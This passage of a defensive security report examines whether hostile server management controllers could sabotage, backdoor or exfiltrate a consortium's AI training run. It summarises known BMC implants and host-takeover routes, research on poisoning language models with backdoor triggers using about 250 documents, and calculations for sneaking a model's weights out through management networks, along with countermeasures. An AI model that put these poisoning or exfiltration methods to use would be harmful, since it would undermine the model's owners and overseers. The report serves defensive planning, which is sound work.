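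Many owners had not installed updates anyway. Eclypsium counted 7,799 iLO controllers on the public internet, of which 5,126 were iLO 4 and 2,322 were iLO 3. Older generations are still in service, and in Moore's 2026 data, iLO 4 accounts for 7,816 of the 14,579 HPE controllers that gave out a value derived from the administrator's password. Few of these are likely to be in AI training clusters, which use much newer hardware. The faked upgrade is more relevant to a consortium, because any controller that installs its own updates could in principle fake one.

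### How much of this rests on Amnpardaz

Nearly everything known about iLOBleed comes from a single company. The press reports quote its analysis, and SecurityWeek presents the discovery as the company's claim. Critical Insight wrote that nobody had observed the implant outside Iran. None of the other companies and volunteers discussed here reported finding it on their own or a client's servers.

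Volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) began scanning the internet for exposed iLO controllers on 1 January 2022. They warned owners in two rounds and closed the case on 9 March. The case file by Hulshof, *DIVD-2021-00039*, records the notifications but no infections. This is weak evidence that the servers were free of implants, because the volunteers were looking for vulnerable servers and could not easily read the firmware from outside.

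Amnpardaz also has a commercial interest in reporting such implants. Its Padvish brand advertises a service for detecting and repairing hidden threats in iLO firmware and calls the discovery "a major breakthrough in the cybersecurity world".

However, Amnpardaz gave outsiders material to check. It published checksums (short codes calculated from a file that change if the file changes) for both infected and original firmware, and released an open-source scanner. HPE had a commercial reason to dispute the report, but its notice linked the implant to a real flaw in its product. So the implant's existence seems well supported, but the number of victims, how the attackers got in, and their purpose still rest on Amnpardaz's word or on guesswork.

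### A change that outlasted its tenant

In a 2019 experiment it named Cloudborne, Eclypsium showed that a controller can carry altered firmware from one customer to the next in a bare-metal cloud, where successive customers rent the same whole physical servers.

Eclypsium rented a server with a Supermicro board from IBM's SoftLayer service and noted its serial numbers. It then installed controller firmware with one bit changed inside a comment, which had no effect on how the controller worked, and added an extra administrator account to the controller. After returning the server, the researchers rented servers until they got the same one back.

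IBM's clean-up removed the extra account but left the altered firmware in place. Eclypsium reported that the controller's logs and root password also carried over from one customer to the next. A previous tenant who knew that password might have been able to use it against the next tenant.

IBM replied that it would reinstall the factory firmware on every controller before giving a server to another customer, even if the controller already reported an up-to-date version. It would also erase the logs and generate new passwords. IBM rated the problem as low in severity and said it knew of no customer data at risk, but Eclypsium thought the problem was critical.

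The experiment covered only one provider and one type of board. Eclypsium's change did nothing to resist removal, so IBM's remedy would have erased it. But if a provider installs the factory firmware through the running controller, an implant that fakes upgrades could survive. iLOBleed has faked upgrades in practice, though against its victims' administrators and not against a cloud provider's clean-up.

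Cloudborne is the closest published parallel to consortium members taking turns on the same servers, because the tenant had full, legitimate control of the host and needed no access to the provider's other systems. A consortium could close this route by preventing host administrators from updating the controller.

### Extortion without an implant

Criminals have often attacked servers through a controller without changing its firmware. The best-known case is the JungleSec ransomware. BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported in December 2018 that the attackers had entered servers through IPMI. One victim's controller still had the manufacturer's default password. Another victim had disabled the administrator account, but the attackers still got in, possibly through a flaw.

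The attackers used the controller's remote console to restart the server in a maintenance mode that gave them full rights on the host. They then downloaded an ordinary encryption program, ran it by hand, and demanded a ransom of 0.3 bitcoin. They needed only the console and the power switch to attack the host, so they didn't have to hide anything in the controller. Restoring the host and closing the way into the controller would have removed their access, unless they had also changed something on the controller.

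Ransom notes on controllers' login pages are more ambiguous evidence of an implant. Eclypsium found 44 exposed iLO controllers with signs of ransomware on the login screen. In July 2026, Help Net Security described a note on an iLO 4 that claimed the server's data was encrypted and demanded 0.3 bitcoin. Nobody had confirmed that any file on the disk was encrypted. Such a note proves that someone reached the management interface and changed its text, but not that they altered the firmware. On an old controller, the note may also be years old.

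These cases help in judging how common implants are. Someone who wants money quickly has little reason to develop firmware for a particular controller when a guessed password is enough. An implant is worth the effort for someone who expects to lose password access or wants to remain on the machine after its owner has cleaned it.

### The Supermicro allegations

*The Big Hack*, an October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek article by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley, alleged that Chinese military operatives had tiny chips added to Supermicro motherboards at factories in China. The chips allegedly connected to the BMC and opened the servers to outside attackers. According to the article, the attack affected almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and 17 unnamed people confirmed parts of the account.

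Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's article in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. Supermicro hired an investigations firm, Nardello & Co., which tested a sample of its motherboards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the article.

Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with *The Long Hack*, which described three episodes: Pentagon servers that investigators in 2010 found sending data to China, a 2014 intrusion at Intel through Supermicro's update website, and FBI warnings to companies about added chips. Some sources were now named, including former officials and executives who recalled being briefed on the matter. Supermicro called the article a mishmash of inaccurate allegations and said that no government agency had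 ever contacted it about such investigations.

Neither article gave outsiders a chip from a Supermicro server or a sample of altered controller firmware to examine. The named sources in 2021 make the claims somewhat more credible, but they were mostly repeating what others had told them. Two of the three episodes would not count as BMC implants even if every detail were right, since the Pentagon story is about the code that starts the host and the Intel story is about a download from a website.

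The attack alleged in 2018 is technically plausible. At a conference that December, the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a prototype that sat on the connection between a Supermicro board's flash chip and its controller and changed the code as the controller loaded it. The demonstration is not evidence that anyone installed such a device in a factory. No physical example has appeared in eight years, so a consortium should treat the allegation as unproven and not use it as evidence of how often implants occur.

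### Reports from 2025 and 2026

No public report from 2025 or 2026 confirms a new BMC implant. iLOBleed was still the only implant in Moore's August 2026 list of evidence that attackers had exploited these devices. In 2025, the US government listed CVE-2024-54085 as an exploited flaw, which is evidence that attackers had broken into controllers but not that they left code behind.

Several recent findings concern ways to install an implant. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026), published by the firmware security company Binarly, describes a long effort to repair the firmware check on Supermicro boards. A flaw disclosed in January 2025 let attackers bypass the check and install malicious firmware. Supermicro issued a fix, but Binarly researchers found a way around it and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. The researchers demonstrated these weaknesses themselves and did not report finding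 implants on customers' boards.

Supermicro similarly said in its June 2026 *Vulnerability Disclosure*, about another set of flaws, that it was not aware of any malicious use. But a manufacturer has no general view of the firmware on its customers' boards, so it would probably learn of an implant only if a customer found one and reported it.

### Why so few cases are known

One implant has been confirmed in about two decades of IPMI 2.0. Implants could be rare, and for good reasons. An implant has to suit a particular controller, and a mistake can leave the board unusable. Criminals usually have easier options, as JungleSec showed. A group that uses an implant it worked hard to build also risks losing it, because once one victim finds it, the others know what to look for.

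It could equally mean that few people look. Security software runs on the host and cannot read the controller's code, and reading the code from the controller itself is difficult. Critical Insight noted that HPE did not let customers read iLO firmware directly, so Amnpardaz had to exploit known flaws to extract it, and its scanner relied on flaws as well. An ordinary company in 2022 therefore had to exploit its own server to run the available test for iLOBleed, and Critical Insight advised customers against running it because it might void their warranty.

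Many organisations do not keep track of their BMCs. Justin Beals, who runs the compliance company Strike Graph, said in SC Media's *IPMI bug in BMCs found after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers* that BMCs "almost never show up in a normal vulnerability scan or asset inventory". Research attention is also limited. Eclypsium staff complained in 2026 that stories about AI security were crowding out work on low-level infrastructure. Security vendors have an interest in saying such things, but customers can check for themselves that the firmware is hard to read.

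Large surveys do not show how common implants are either. Moore's team examined about 130,000 devices on internal networks, but it tested them for flaws and weak passwords. Such a scan can show that an intruder could get into a controller, but not whether one has already changed its firmware. To make a useful estimate, someone would have to read the flash chips of a large random sample of servers and compare the contents with the manufacturers' originals. Even that would miss code hidden among the settings unless the survey covered those too.

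The way iLOBleed was discovered is the best reason to suspect that other implants exist. It displayed the wrong login page and repeatedly destroyed its victims' disks. An implant that copied the correct page and left the disks alone would have given administrators far less reason to investigate. iLOBleed is therefore likely to be easier to notice than most such implants, if others exist.

Building an implant has probably also become easier. Moore's history of the field includes a 2021 leak of source code for AMI's MegaRAC firmware. NVIDIA's researchers found firmware update files on the unencrypted disk of a server they had broken into, and used them to study its controller in more detail. Language models now help with the slow work of reading such code, as they did in Moore's project. None of this shows that anyone has built another implant, but the difficulty of building one is a weaker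 reason to think implants are rare than it was in 2021.

Implants are probably rare among criminals, because passwords and ordinary ransomware serve them well enough. This reasoning does not apply to intelligence services, which can afford the development, value access that lasts for years, and do not need to reveal themselves by demanding a ransom. In a consortium of states, some members may have both such a service and staff with legitimate access to the servers.

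## Could a hostile controller alter a training run?

A hostile controller could easily stop or slow a training run, because resetting the host is one of its normal functions. Changing what the model learns is much harder. The controller takes no part in the training calculations, so an attacker who controls it would first have to get into the host, or into a device that supplies the host with data, and then make a change that the model's owners don't notice. Researchers have demonstrated several ways into the host, mostly on ordinary servers, but none of the studies discussed here altered a training run.

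### Starting the host from other software

An attacker with administrator rights on a controller can use virtual media to start the host from an operating system of their choice. They can then read and change any unencrypted data on the host's disks. On a training host, that may include the training code and the passwords for shared storage.

Secure Boot was off when NVIDIA's researchers got into a host through the remote console, as described above. According to NVIDIA, if it had been on, an attacker in the controller could have switched it off in the host's UEFI settings, unless a password protected those settings.

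During a normal start, according to Moore, a Dell server's controller presents virtual disks to the host, and the main processor runs tools from them before any operating system loads. A hostile controller could supply different contents. Moore says this follows from the documented design and does not report an attack that used it. Secure Boot might still limit what could run from such a disk.

A consortium can make this route much harder by turning on Secure Boot, setting a UEFI password and encrypting the disks. The attacker also needs the host to restart, and a training job detects when one of its hosts goes offline.

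### Changing the host's boot firmware or settings

NVIDIA's team also switched Secure Boot off by writing directly to the flash chip that holds the host's boot firmware and settings. A UEFI password would presumably not have stopped them, because it protects the setup screens, which they did not use.

The controller's access to this chip is usually deliberate, since administrators need to update boot firmware remotely. Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny (2018) studied HPE's iLO 4 in *Subverting your server through its BMC* and found that the controller's update format also carried new boot firmware for the host. The format had a field for the oldest acceptable version, but HPE had set it to zero, so the controller would install older firmware with known flaws.

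Moore counted how many management commands can affect the host. His inventory has 1,498 entries, covering 1,294 distinct commands from 19 vendors:

| What the command reaches | Entries |
|---|---|
| The host's chips, memory or boot firmware directly | 252 |
| Firmware settings, boot order and passwords | 405 |
| Reading the host's state through its hardware | 381 |
| Console, virtual media and power | 460 |

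Most of these are deliberate features, and Moore did not use every one in an attack. But the first two rows contain 657 entries, so blocking this route by disabling individual commands would be a lot of work for a consortium.

A better defence is for the host's processor to check the signature on its boot firmware before running it, using a key that the controller cannot change. This protects the code but not necessarily the settings, which have to remain changeable, and NVIDIA's team only needed to change a setting.

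### Reading and writing the host's memory

Some controllers can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the host's memory while the host is running. Devices such as network cards use DMA to transfer data without involving the main processor. An attacker in the controller could use it without restarting the host, and the host's operating system may not detect anything unusual.

The best evidence is for HPE's iLO 4. Périgaud and colleagues found in 2017 that they could bypass its web server's login, take over the controller, and use DMA to get full rights on the host. They reported the flaw, CVE-2017-12542, to HP in February of that year, and HP fixed it in May without announcing what it had fixed. HPE later linked the flaw to the iLOBleed implant.

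The security company Synacktiv, where Périgaud worked, then connected a modified iLO 4 to PCILeech, a public tool for attacks on memory. *Using your BMC as a DMA device* reports that the tool found the kernel of a running Linux system in memory and inserted new code into it in 2 minutes and 38 seconds, without knowing beforehand where to look. Copying memory was slow, at about one megabyte per second, so reading one terabyte would take more than 11 days, but inserting code requires reading only a small part of the memory.

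*Defeating NotPetya from your iLO* (Guinet, Gazet and colleagues, March 2019) describes a more benign use of the same access. NotPetya is malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017. It restarts an infected computer into its own small program, which encrypts the index of the files on the disk and displays a ransom demand. The encryption key stays in memory while the computer is locked.

In *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4*, Czarny, Gazet and colleagues infected a Windows 10 server and let NotPetya lock it. Through the controller, they read the key from memory and altered NotPetya's program so that it used the key to undo its own encryption. Each read or write took less than a third of a second. A person still had to press Enter, and files that NotPetya had encrypted earlier, while Windows was running, stayed encrypted. The experiment matters for training runs because the controller changed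 what a running program did on a host that nobody could log in to.

The evidence that Dell's controllers can read host memory is much weaker than some summaries imply. In *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller’s Kind Approach to the RAM*, Iooss (2019) reported that all the promising leads had failed. He had full control of an iDRAC 8 in a PowerEdge R730 server, but he could not reach the host's memory through the virtual USB devices, a programmable chip next to the controller or a hidden device on the PCIe bus. Moore's slides nevertheless cite the study as an example of reading host memory from an iDRAC.

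One open question was the small processor that handles the PCIe connection and receives its firmware from the iDRAC. In the slides for his talk *iDRACKAR* (2019), Iooss thought an attacker could probably use this processor to reach the host's memory, but he had not done it. He also expected that much of the analysis would not apply to iDRAC 9, which has a different design.

ASPEED's chips matter more for AI clusters than iLO 4 because they dominate the market, but Moore's DEF CON slides list memory access as proven on iLO 4 and as work in progress on ASPEED. The older AST2400 and AST2500 can reach only the first four gigabytes of the host's memory. On the AST2600, Moore found a link that can write to a much larger range of memory but cannot read it, so an attacker would have to know in advance where to write.

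The main defence is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a part of the host's processor that limits which memory each device can reach. Moore notes that it hinders these attacks on ASPEED's chips, but he also lists ways to switch it off from the controller by interfering with the host's firmware or startup. A consortium that relies on the IOMMU therefore has to protect the boot settings too.

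### Firmware in accelerators and network cards

The controllers in a GPU server can also deliver firmware updates to the accelerators. Hostile firmware on an accelerator would be close to the training arithmetic. None of the controller studies discussed here tested this route, so the risk is an inference from the controllers' role in updates.

A controller can deliver an altered file but cannot sign it with the manufacturer's key, so an accelerator that checks the signature itself and refuses old versions should reject the file. But Périgaud and colleagues found that on iLO 4, each startup stage checked the signature of the next, while nothing checked the first stage at boot. An accelerator with a similar gap could run altered code despite checking signatures, though nobody cited here has reported such a gap in an accelerator.

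The BlueField cards, which carry storage traffic, may be easier targets. Someone who took over one could in principle alter training data on its way from storage, without touching the host's memory. Encrypting and authenticating the traffic between the storage servers and the host's own software would prevent this, as long as the card didn't hold the keys.

### Changing power and clock limits

Controllers regulate power and cooling, so some of them can also slow the host down. Moore found that six vendors' firmware includes a command that passes settings to AMD processors through a side channel. The command can lower the processor's power limit and clock speed and throttle its memory. The firmware registers it at the User level, which is low enough for an account meant only to read sensors to use it. Moore did not establish that every device enforces this level, or the other registered levels,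 as written.

The command applies to AMD's main processors, so it could affect eight-GPU servers that use them, but not the GB200's compute trays, which use NVIDIA's main processors. A lower power limit slows a calculation without changing the answer, although researchers have used voltage changes to cause errors in protected workloads. Operators can close this route by disabling IPMI or removing low-level accounts, and can monitor each host's speed to detect its use.

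### How many current machines these routes reach

A table in Moore's Black Hat slides covers seven products: iLO 4, three generations of Supermicro boards, NVIDIA's BlueField-3, H3C's HDM3 and Dell's iDRAC10. Its five steps are getting a session without a login, raising a limited account to administrator, gaining full rights on the controller's operating system, replacing the controller's firmware, and getting from the firmware into the host. The last two steps were the hardest.

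The table includes results on two kinds of access to the host, control over how it boots and access to its memory. Boot control is available on most servers because administrators need it. Proven access to a running host's memory is much rarer, and the clearest public demonstrations are still those on iLO 4. The DEF CON slides describe the overall goal, running code on the host without any login, as mostly complete but "spotty".

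In *Penetrating Machine Learning Servers via Exploiting BMC Vulnerability*, a 2024 paper from the Beijing Institute of Technology, Liu, Qiu and colleagues used a flaw in a server's controller to plant a backdoor in the host's Linux system and gain full rights there. They also got past a protection that loads the core of Linux at a random place in memory so that attackers won't know where to write. They say an attacker could then read the server's memory or run any program.

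The abstract does not name the server model or mention an experiment on a training job. "Machine learning" seems to describe the servers' usual use more than anything specific about the attack. The paper does add a second research group that got from a controller into a running Linux host, and most training clusters run Linux. Researchers at the security company Immunity had also given practical examples of moving between controller and host in *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC* in 2018.

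Nobody has publicly demonstrated these routes on a GB200 compute tray. A cautious consortium should assume that a hostile controller can take over its host at the next restart, unless tests on the consortium's own hardware show otherwise. The consortium has less reason to assume that the controller can change a running host.

### Stopping or slowing the run

An attacker who only wants to disrupt training can often cut a host's power with just an Operator account, and doesn't need to know anything about the job.

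Losing one host usually stops a large training run, because each host processes different data and the hosts must combine their results before any of them can start the next step. The operators then replace the lost host and restart the job from the last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's state.

Suppose a run uses 2,000 hosts and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. A sudden reset of one host loses 15 minutes of work on average. If restarting takes another 10 minutes, the reset wastes 2,000 × 25 minutes, or about 830 host-hours. Resetting one host several times a day would waste thousands of host-hours, but the operators would soon take that host out of the job.

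Slowing a host has a similar effect. If 1,999 hosts finish a step in 10 seconds and the last one takes 15, every step takes 15 seconds and the run loses a third of its speed. Operators can find the slow host by timing each one, but they may blame a faulty part or a cooling problem. In a consortium, a member could slow a host to delay a model it no longer wanted the others to have.

### Changing what the model learns

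Altering the model itself requires much more knowledge of the job. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. Each host measures the errors on its own share of the data and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight to reduce those errors. The hosts then average their gradients and all apply the same adjustment.

An attacker inside one host could change the data, the training code, the gradient or a saved checkpoint. To do this usefully, they would have to know how the job stores its data and divides work between hosts, and which software version it runs. Random changes would probably crash the job or have no lasting effect. An outsider would have to work this out from the host, but a consortium member's staff might already know it because they may have written the code.

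Averaging limits one host's influence, but only if its gradient is a normal size. With N hosts, the combined gradient is (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / N, where each g is one host's gradient. If one host adds an error d to its gradient, the average shifts by d / N, which is d / 2,000 in a run with 2,000 hosts. The formula doesn't limit the size of d, but a huge gradient is easy to detect.

An attacker who alters the training data avoids producing abnormal numbers, because the host calculates a correct gradient for the altered text. A single host is enough only if it handles as much text as the attacker needs to alter. If 2,000 hosts read equal shares of 10 trillion tokens, each handles 5 billion.

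The best evidence on how much training data an attacker must poison comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. They wanted to know whether an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for large models, or just a fixed number of documents.

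The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the data, each containing normal text followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference.

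The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the data in the study and in the example.

| | Tokens | Share taken up by 420,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter model in the study | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13-billion-parameter model in the study | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
| Example run, all hosts | 10 trillion | 0.0000042% |
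| Example run, one host | 5 billion | 0.0084% |

One host would therefore have to alter only about one in 12,000 of the tokens it handles. On this measure, a single host handles far more data than the attack would need.

The example run has 38 times as much data as the largest run in the study, so nobody knows whether 250 documents would still be enough. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour. A consortium would worry more about a model that gave one member subtly bad advice or wrote insecure code on command, and the study doesn't show how many documents that would take.

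Backdoors can also fade with further training. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean data. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed in. A backdoor planted early in a long run might therefore be weak by the end.

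This matters less for fine-tuning, the shorter training that then teaches a model to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning usually involves less data and fewer hosts, so one host handles a larger share of the data, and there is less clean training afterwards to weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage.

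The example of equal shares is also a simplification. Large models often don't fit on one host, so several hosts work on different parts of the model for the same text, and possibly only some of them load the data. Changing the data would be harder from a host that never handles the original text.

### How likely is an attack through the controller?

Souly and colleagues considered an attacker who puts documents on the public web or infiltrates a contractor that supplies data. Both would be much easier than planting an implant in a controller. A consortium member has still simpler options, such as contributing poisoned data openly or slipping a change into the shared code. If nobody checks the data and code, an attacker has little reason to bother with controllers.

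Good checks on data and code would make the controller a more attractive target, because it could be used to make changes after those checks. The controller also gives a member influence over hosts that its staff can no longer log in to. An attacker would still need an implant that works on that model of controller, a route into the host and detailed knowledge of the training job. An intelligence service with a colleague on the training team could plausibly obtain all three, but a criminal group would have little reason to try.

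Moore's August 2026 list of known attacks on controllers doesn't include an altered training run. This is only moderately reassuring, because a successful change would be hard to notice.

### Checks on the run itself

A consortium can look for changes in the run without trusting the controllers. The easiest check is to record hashes (checksums) of all approved code and data and compare them before each job. This would catch a program or dataset altered in storage, but not one altered in memory afterwards. An attacker who controls the host could also make it report the expected hash for an altered file, much as iLOBleed reported upgrades that had not happened.

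Repeating some of the work is more reliable. For a random sample of steps, a second host takes the same weights, fetches the same data independently and recalculates the gradient. If the results differ, at least one host has a problem. The second host should have a different type of controller or belong to a different member, since the same implant could be in both hosts.

The sample doesn't have to be large. If an attacker alters data in k separate steps and the consortium repeats a fraction p of each host's steps, the chance of repeating at least one altered step is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 250 altered steps, that chance is 92 percent when p is 1 percent and 22 percent when p is 0.1 percent. For a run on 2,000 hosts, repeating 1 percent of the work takes about 20 more hosts.

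The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot predict which steps will be repeated, that the comparison detects every altered step, and that the altered documents are in different steps. The odds of detection fall if the documents are concentrated in a few steps. Even an unaltered step may give slightly different totals when repeated, because accelerators may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The consortium would have to use software settings that fix the order, or decide how large a difference to accept.

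Operators can compare the gradients of different hosts within the same step without repeating any computation. A host whose gradient is far larger than the others', or points in an unusual direction, deserves investigation. This check would catch crude tampering and faulty chips, but it would probably miss a few altered documents, because hosts process different texts and their gradients already differ.

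Operators should also account for every restart, because an attacker who uses the boot route has to restart the host. The controller's event log is poor evidence, since hostile firmware can edit it. The job scheduler and the network switches keep separate records of when a host went offline and came back, and any restart in them without a matching maintenance request is worth examining. This check doesn't help against an attacker who writes to the memory of a running host.

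Testing the finished model is the least reliable way to detect tampering. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally unless a test contains the trigger. A consortium that becomes suspicious later can repeat the suspect host's steps on other machines if it has kept the intermediate checkpoints and a record of which host processed which data.

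## Could a hostile controller copy the model's weights?

A hostile controller could help a thief steal a model's weights, but it probably wouldn't be enough on its own. The thief has to reach the weights in readable form and then get about a terabyte of data out of the building. A controller is little help in reaching the weights, because the thief would usually have to take over a host first. It is more useful for getting the data out, because it may have a network connection that the limits on the cluster's ordinary traffic don't cover. No public case of stolen weights is known to involve a controller, so the risk is inferred from how the machines work and from attacks on other kinds of data.

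### Where the weights are readable

During training, the weights are in the accelerators' memory, and the chips need them unencrypted for calculations. A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so the training software divides it among many. If one copy of a one-terabyte model is spread evenly over a GB200 rack, each of the 72 accelerators holds about 14 gigabytes, and the four on one compute tray hold about 56. An attacker who could read one tray would get an eighteenth of the model.

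The weights usually also pass through the host's memory when the job saves a checkpoint. Each host collects its accelerators' share of the weights and sends it over the network to storage servers. Some training software keeps part of the model in host memory all the time to save accelerator memory.

Stored checkpoints are the most convenient target because they are complete and don't change while someone copies them. Copying from the memory of a running training job is less reliable because every step changes the weights, so pieces read hours apart come from different versions of the model and may not work together. The finished weights are worth more than an early checkpoint, and an implant can wait until training ends to copy them.

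### Which of these a controller can reach

The table assumes that the cluster does not encrypt the weights in host memory, on the network or in storage.

| Where the weights are | Directly from a controller | After taking over the host |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | No published demonstration | Yes, through the accelerators' normal software |
| Host memory | On some models, slowly | Yes |
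| Checkpoints on their way to storage | Possibly, through the processor on a BlueField card | Yes |
| Checkpoints on storage servers | Only by restarting a storage server from other software | Yes, with the job's storage password |

None of the research discussed so far shows a controller reading accelerator memory. The best evidence on host memory is still the work on HPE's iLO 4, where copying ran at about one megabyte per second. At that speed, copying 56 gigabytes would take more than 15 hours. If the job saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes and reused the same memory each time, the controller could copy less than 2 gigabytes before the contents changed.

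Direct access to memory is better suited to stealing small secrets, such as the job's password for the checkpoint storage. Once an attacker has found the password, copying it takes a fraction of a second. They could then fetch the complete model from any machine that can reach the storage.

An attacker could also use a storage server's controller to boot the server from other software and read its disks, but large storage systems usually spread each file over several servers, so one server may hold only pieces. Taking over a BlueField card's processor and copying checkpoints as they pass through would be a less certain route.

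A consortium should assume that a hostile controller can take over its host at the next restart, which would give a thief everything in the right-hand column. A member's administrator who already has full rights on a host can reach the weights without a controller, but could use one to get the data out.

### A second way out of the building

Operators usually limit outgoing data on the production network, which carries the cluster's ordinary traffic. A controller with its own port uses separate cables and switches, and often a different firewall. Dell Technologies advises customers to isolate the management network and never expose it to the internet. If the controller shares the host's port, Dell recommends a VLAN, which labels the two kinds of traffic to keep them separate on the same cable.

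If the management network had no outside connection, nobody could send the weights out over it. But operators often want to log in to controllers from elsewhere, and in a consortium each member may want to monitor them from its own capital. The weights could leave through any of these connections, so the members have to agree on who approves each one.

A thief on the host can pass data to the controller without using the production network. For example, if the product lets the host write to a virtual media drive, that data crosses the management network to the administrator's computer. The serial console also carries any text the host prints to it. These are ordinary features, so this kind of theft does not require an implant.

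### How PLATINUM moved files past the firewall

Attackers have already used a management channel to hide traffic from a computer's own defences. PLATINUM is a hacking group that has targeted organisations in South and Southeast Asia. Axios' *Notorious Platinum hacker group resurfaces* (2019) describes it as secretive and thought to be state-sponsored.

In 2017, Microsoft reported that the PLATINUM hacking group's file-transfer tool had started using Intel's Active Management Technology (AMT), a remote-management feature for business PCs. AMT runs on a small processor in the PC's chipset, with its own operating system and network software. It works much like a BMC that shares the host's network cable.

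AMT can give the PC a virtual serial port and carry the port's data over the network. PLATINUM's tool communicated through this port, so its traffic bypassed the operating system's network software, and the PC's firewall and monitoring programs could not see it. The channel works even when networking is disabled in the operating system, as long as the network cable is plugged in.

PLATINUM used AMT's serial feature without exploiting a flaw in AMT. The feature is off by default and requires a password. Microsoft did not know whether the group had stolen passwords or had used administrator rights on the PCs to set up AMT. An earlier version of the tool communicated over the ordinary network, so PLATINUM already had a working channel when it switched to this stealthier one.

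The case is a limited precedent for stealing weights. Microsoft found the tool on only a handful of computers and demonstrated it sending malware to a PC, which requires far less data than copying a model. The traffic was hidden only from software on the PC. It still passed through network switches, where an operator measuring traffic could have noticed it.

### How long a terabyte takes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by a connection's speed in bits per second gives the number of seconds needed to send it. A serial line carries data slightly slower than its nominal speed, because it normally sends ten bits for every byte. At 115,200 baud, a common console speed, it carries 11,520 bytes per second.

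| Connection | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| One controller port at 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| One connection at 10 megabits per second | About 9 days |
| One serial line at 115,200 baud | About 1,000 days |
| 1,000 such serial lines at once | About 1 day |
| 12,371 controllers at 100 kilobits per second each | 1 hour 48 minutes |

The first row assumes that the controller can send data at its port's full speed, which its small processor may be too slow to do. The last two rows assume that the network beyond the controllers can carry their combined traffic. A thief could also halve all of these times by first rounding each weight from eight bits to four, though this would make the model somewhat worse.

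### Why the limit has to cover the whole network

A thief who controlled many hosts could copy the model by sending a different slice through each host's serial console. A single console would need almost three years to send the whole model, but the 2,500 or so compute trays that go with 10,000 accelerators could together send it in under ten hours, without any line exceeding its normal speed.

The last row of the table shows the same problem with network ports. The 12,371 controllers in the GB200 example could together send the model in less than two hours even if each were limited to 100 kilobits per second. That limit is barely faster than one serial line, and an operator might think it very strict. An attacker might well control thousands of these controllers, because each runs one of only five firmware packages.

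The consortium therefore has to limit the total traffic leaving the management network. For stealing one terabyte to take at least a year, that total must stay below about 254 kilobits per second, or roughly 20 bits per second for each controller. The production network needs its own limit, and the two limits have to be added together because a thief can use both networks. If a controller shares its host's port, its traffic must count towards the production limit.

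A separate device at the edge of the network has to enforce the limit, because a hostile controller could ignore its own settings. The controller's firmware may also lack suitable settings. An older version of OpenBMC's *Network security considerations* says that the firmware does not support filtering or logging network messages.

### How much data controllers normally send

Whether such a low limit is practical depends on how much management traffic has to leave the building. No one seems to have published a measurement for a large AI cluster, so a consortium would have to measure its own.

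If each of the 12,371 controllers sent a 10-kilobyte report on its sensors and events every minute, together they would send roughly 16 megabits per second, or 178 gigabytes a day. These ordinary reports would add up to the size of the model in less than six days. A thief sending 10 megabits per second would increase this traffic by about 60 percent, which operators should notice. At 1 megabit per second, the increase would be only 6 percent, but the theft would take about 93 days.

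But a monitoring server inside the building could condense the full reports to one kilobyte per rack per minute and send out only the condensed versions. The 139 racks would then need only about 19 kilobits per second, well within the 254-kilobit limit. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take almost 14 years.

The largest routine transfers, such as firmware updates and operating system images, are incoming, so a limit on outgoing data would barely affect them. It would affect remote consoles more because they send out live video, and staff might have to do console work on site.

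### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for protecting weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls on sensitive data |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Monitoring of copies of the weights |
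| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes the weights harder to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Hardware-enforced limits on output rate |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

A consortium of states that distrust one another needs at least SL4, since its members may have intelligence services of this kind. SL3 covers insiders, but mainly those without state help, such as disgruntled employees.

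RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The disruption should be smaller in a training cluster than in a service with customers, because little data has to leave the cluster until the training run ends. Even for a service, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an online essay, argues that a limit on total uploads might protect the weights after an attacker had completely taken over the servers. Such a limit is attractive because it works even if the controllers are hostile.

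### The draft standard for SL5

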